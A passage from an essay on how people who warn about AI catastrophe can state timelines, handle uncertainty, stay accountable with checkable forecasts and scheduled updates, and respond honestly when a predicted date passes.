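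That need not be a bad thing, because the new date is for an ability. People can check what AI systems can do before any disaster happens, and forecasters have a track record on such predictions. The warning could then give a year for the ability and a condition for the disaster, for example: "I expect AI to do all of a company's research by 2029. If we still can't tell when it is lying, we will be in serious danger." Some people will remember only "danger by 2029", but others could correct them by quoting the full warning.

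The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a condition and an outcome but no year. Such a claim can persuade people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about the book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 percent lowered them.

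The audience had chosen to come, and half of them already put the risk at 50 percent or more, so we can't generalize from their reaction to the general public's. There was also no comparison event with a dated warning. But the event does show that people can be alarmed without a deadline.

Evidence is mixed on whether leaving the timing open makes a warning more persuasive. Ballard and Lewandowsky (2015), in *When, not if*, compared two ways of presenting the same climate projections. One gave a range of warming by 2065, and the other said that a fixed amount of warming would occur between 2054 and 2083. People who saw the second version took the threat more seriously and were more supportive of action. But Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues, who included both of the original researchers, found no such effect for climate change or disease. They also noted that, in the original study, the second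 version's introduction was less than half as long as the first's, which may have made it easier to follow.

A more basic objection is that nothing can count against an untimed claim until it is too late. In an essay posted on LessWrong as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. Their complaint has some force. The title will be wrong if somebody builds a superintelligence and people survive, but nothing that happens before then can contradict it. Its defenders would have to find smaller predictions that follow from the same theory and can be checked sooner, such as how AI systems behave in tests as they become more capable.

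People may infer a year even when a warning leaves it out. Yudkowsky said of Cotra's timelines that it was better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had been hinting at dates for years. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, which the commenter took to imply a median of late 2028. Yudkowsky had also argued against late dates far more often than against early ones. A bet and a gloomy joke are poor evidence of a forecast, but his critics will quote them if 2030 passes without a catastrophe.

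The last form of warning gives uncertainty about the date as the reason to act. Lewandowsky et al. (2014) argue that greater uncertainty about climate change makes harmful consequences more likely. The same can be true of uncertainty about timing. Two forecasters might both have a median of 2040 for some dangerous kind of AI. The first spreads her estimate evenly over 2035 to 2045, so she sees no chance of it by the end of 2030. The second is less certain and spreads his evenly over 2027 to 2053, so he puts the chance at 15 percent and has more reason to hurry.

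This doesn't work for everyone. If both forecasters had a median of 2029, the less certain one would think it more likely that the world would still be waiting after 2030. But preparation that takes a long time can make sense on most timelines. Toner explains that people who thought advanced AI might be 10 or 20 years away argued for starting at once, because safety research and international agreements could take decades. Lunt agrees, although he thinks the timeline in *AI 2027* is far too early. He writes that learning a gunman will shoot you in 15 minutes instead of five doesn't much change what you should do.

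Uncertainty might change how much you spend, though. A warning based on it can justify a research program more easily than a halt to AI development, because a halt costs more and so needs a higher probability of danger. The same argument can also justify preparing for any danger that nobody can rule out. People who use it should therefore say roughly how likely they think the danger is, which means returning to the first form of warning.

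### Staying answerable

Experiments support giving a number or a range instead of a vague word, and admitting uncertainty at the start. Nobody seems to have tested the rest of the advice in this section on an audience, so it rests on judgment and a few examples.

Someone who warns without giving a deadline can compensate with small forecasts that can be checked soon. The grading of *AI 2027* is a good model. Lifland and Kokotajlo listed every numerical prediction and its result in a public spreadsheet, and went through the story almost sentence by sentence. They gave themselves credit for predicting that AI personal assistants would appear in mid-2025 and struggle to find users. They also recorded that OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion by October 2025, whereas in the story, companies reached that figure in June.

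Even a fairly small number of forecasts can reveal something about a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose someone makes 20 predictions and gives each an 80 percent chance. If he is as accurate as he claims, he has a 63 percent chance of getting at least 16 right. If he is right only half the time, that chance is less than 1 percent. These odds hold only if the predictions are independent, and AI predictions often aren't. He should also start making these forecasts before the date of his main prediction passes, because in an early experiment by LeClerc, better forecasts did not win back lost trust.

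Some people, like the speakers at the 2018 talk, have reasons to keep a date private. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* wished they would publish a hash of it, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, but once the forecaster reveals the text, anyone can check that it matches. A forecaster could cheat by publishing codes for ten years and revealing only the right one, so listeners should ask to see the text behind every code.

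Updates are more convincing if they come on a schedule. Forecasters who revise their dates every quarter, as the AI Futures Project has roughly done, will sometimes move them earlier, and nobody can say that they only speak up when their forecasts are in trouble. Each update should give both the most likely year and the median in its first sentence: "2028 is the single most likely year, but I think it will probably take longer."

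It also helps to report the probability of catastrophe by a fixed date, because readers can check how it changes. An honest forecaster's median date can move back a year every year, which looks like evasion. With a fixed date, if the woman with the 20 percent warning thinks the danger is the same each year, her probability of catastrophe by the end of 2030 should fall to about 15 percent after one quiet year, 11 percent after two and 5 percent after three. If she still says 20 percent at the start of 2029, she must think the yearly danger has about doubled, and she should explain why.

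Finally, a warner can choose in advance when to reconsider. Valentine, a longtime member of the LessWrong community, proposed this in mid-2025 in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He compared it to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. The investor sets the price while he is calm because he knows he will find reasons to hold on later. Valentine worried that talk of AI doom might be like a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever. He asked readers to return to his essay in January 2028 if the danger still seemed imminent.

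He had reasons besides the date. He wrote that fear is useful in a burning house but not in one sinking into quicksand over decades, because nobody can stay frightened that long. He also suspected that some people's dread came more from old emotional pain than from AI. He wanted the community to work out what future it hoped for. He saw that *AI 2027* might change what it was predicting, so he asked people to decide beforehand how they would tell a prediction that had prevented itself from one that had been wrong.

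Habryka objected that 2028 was the wrong year to reconsider. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, and hardly any of them expected something terrible by 2028, so they would learn very little from finding everyone alive and well then. He preferred to reconsider once companies could no longer improve AI just by spending more on computing power and the world had to build many more chips first, a point at which he thought progress might slow markedly. Another participant suggested as a compromise that if 2028 looks much like 2025, people should at least distrust whatever brought the most dramatic forecasts to their attention.

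Habryka was right that one date can't suit everybody. Since then, 2028 has become a better test, but only of some forecasters. In November 2026 the *AI 2027* team's estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 went as high as 65 percent. If it doesn't arrive by then, a listener who gave a forecaster at 65 percent a 50 percent chance of being reliable should lower that to about 26 percent. For a forecaster who said 10 percent, the listener should lower it only to 47 percent.

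Under a fairer rule, each forecaster would reconsider at the late end of his own range. In August, Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for an Automated Coder ended in April 2030, so he saw only a 10 percent chance that it would take longer if development continued at full speed. If there were still no Automated Coder in May 2030, people could fairly ask him to explain. The rule fails for Lifland, whose range ended in 2070. A forecaster that uncertain should choose earlier checkpoints, such as his median, and write down what he expects to see by then.

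### When the date passes

The forecaster should publish a statement soon after the date passes, before other people describe his prediction for him, and begin it with his exact original words and the probability, if he gave one. Mackie's advice to explain false alarms comes from research on bushfires and other local dangers, so it may not work as well for AI, but a forecaster who says nothing would leave the explaining to his critics.

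After the date passes, a forecaster's next statement should depend on the original claim. A forecaster who gave a 20 percent chance could write: "I thought there was a 20 percent chance that AI would kill most people by the end of 2030. It didn't, which I said was more likely. This is slight evidence that I was too worried, and I have lowered my estimate for the next four years." If she has raised her estimate instead, she should say what she has learned about AI that outweighs the years without a catastrophe.

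Someone who said flatly that AI would destroy us by 2030 should write, "I was wrong, and I had no right to be certain." Claiming that he had really meant a 20 percent chance would be dishonest. If he still believes the danger is real, he can say so, but he should treat the timing and the danger as separate questions and admit that he has lost some credibility on both. If he thinks a pause or a new law prevented the disaster, he should point to where he said beforehand how much difference it would make.

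Forecasters should also list their other forecasts that have come due, including how many earlier warnings passed without the predicted event, and give the next forecast in the same form as the last. A forecaster who wants to switch from a year to a condition should do so while the old date is still open. Switching in the same week that the year expires will look evasive, even if the condition is the better way to warn.

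A warner could publish in 2027 most of what he will say in January 2031 if nothing has happened. He would find it much harder to invent an excuse when that date arrives.
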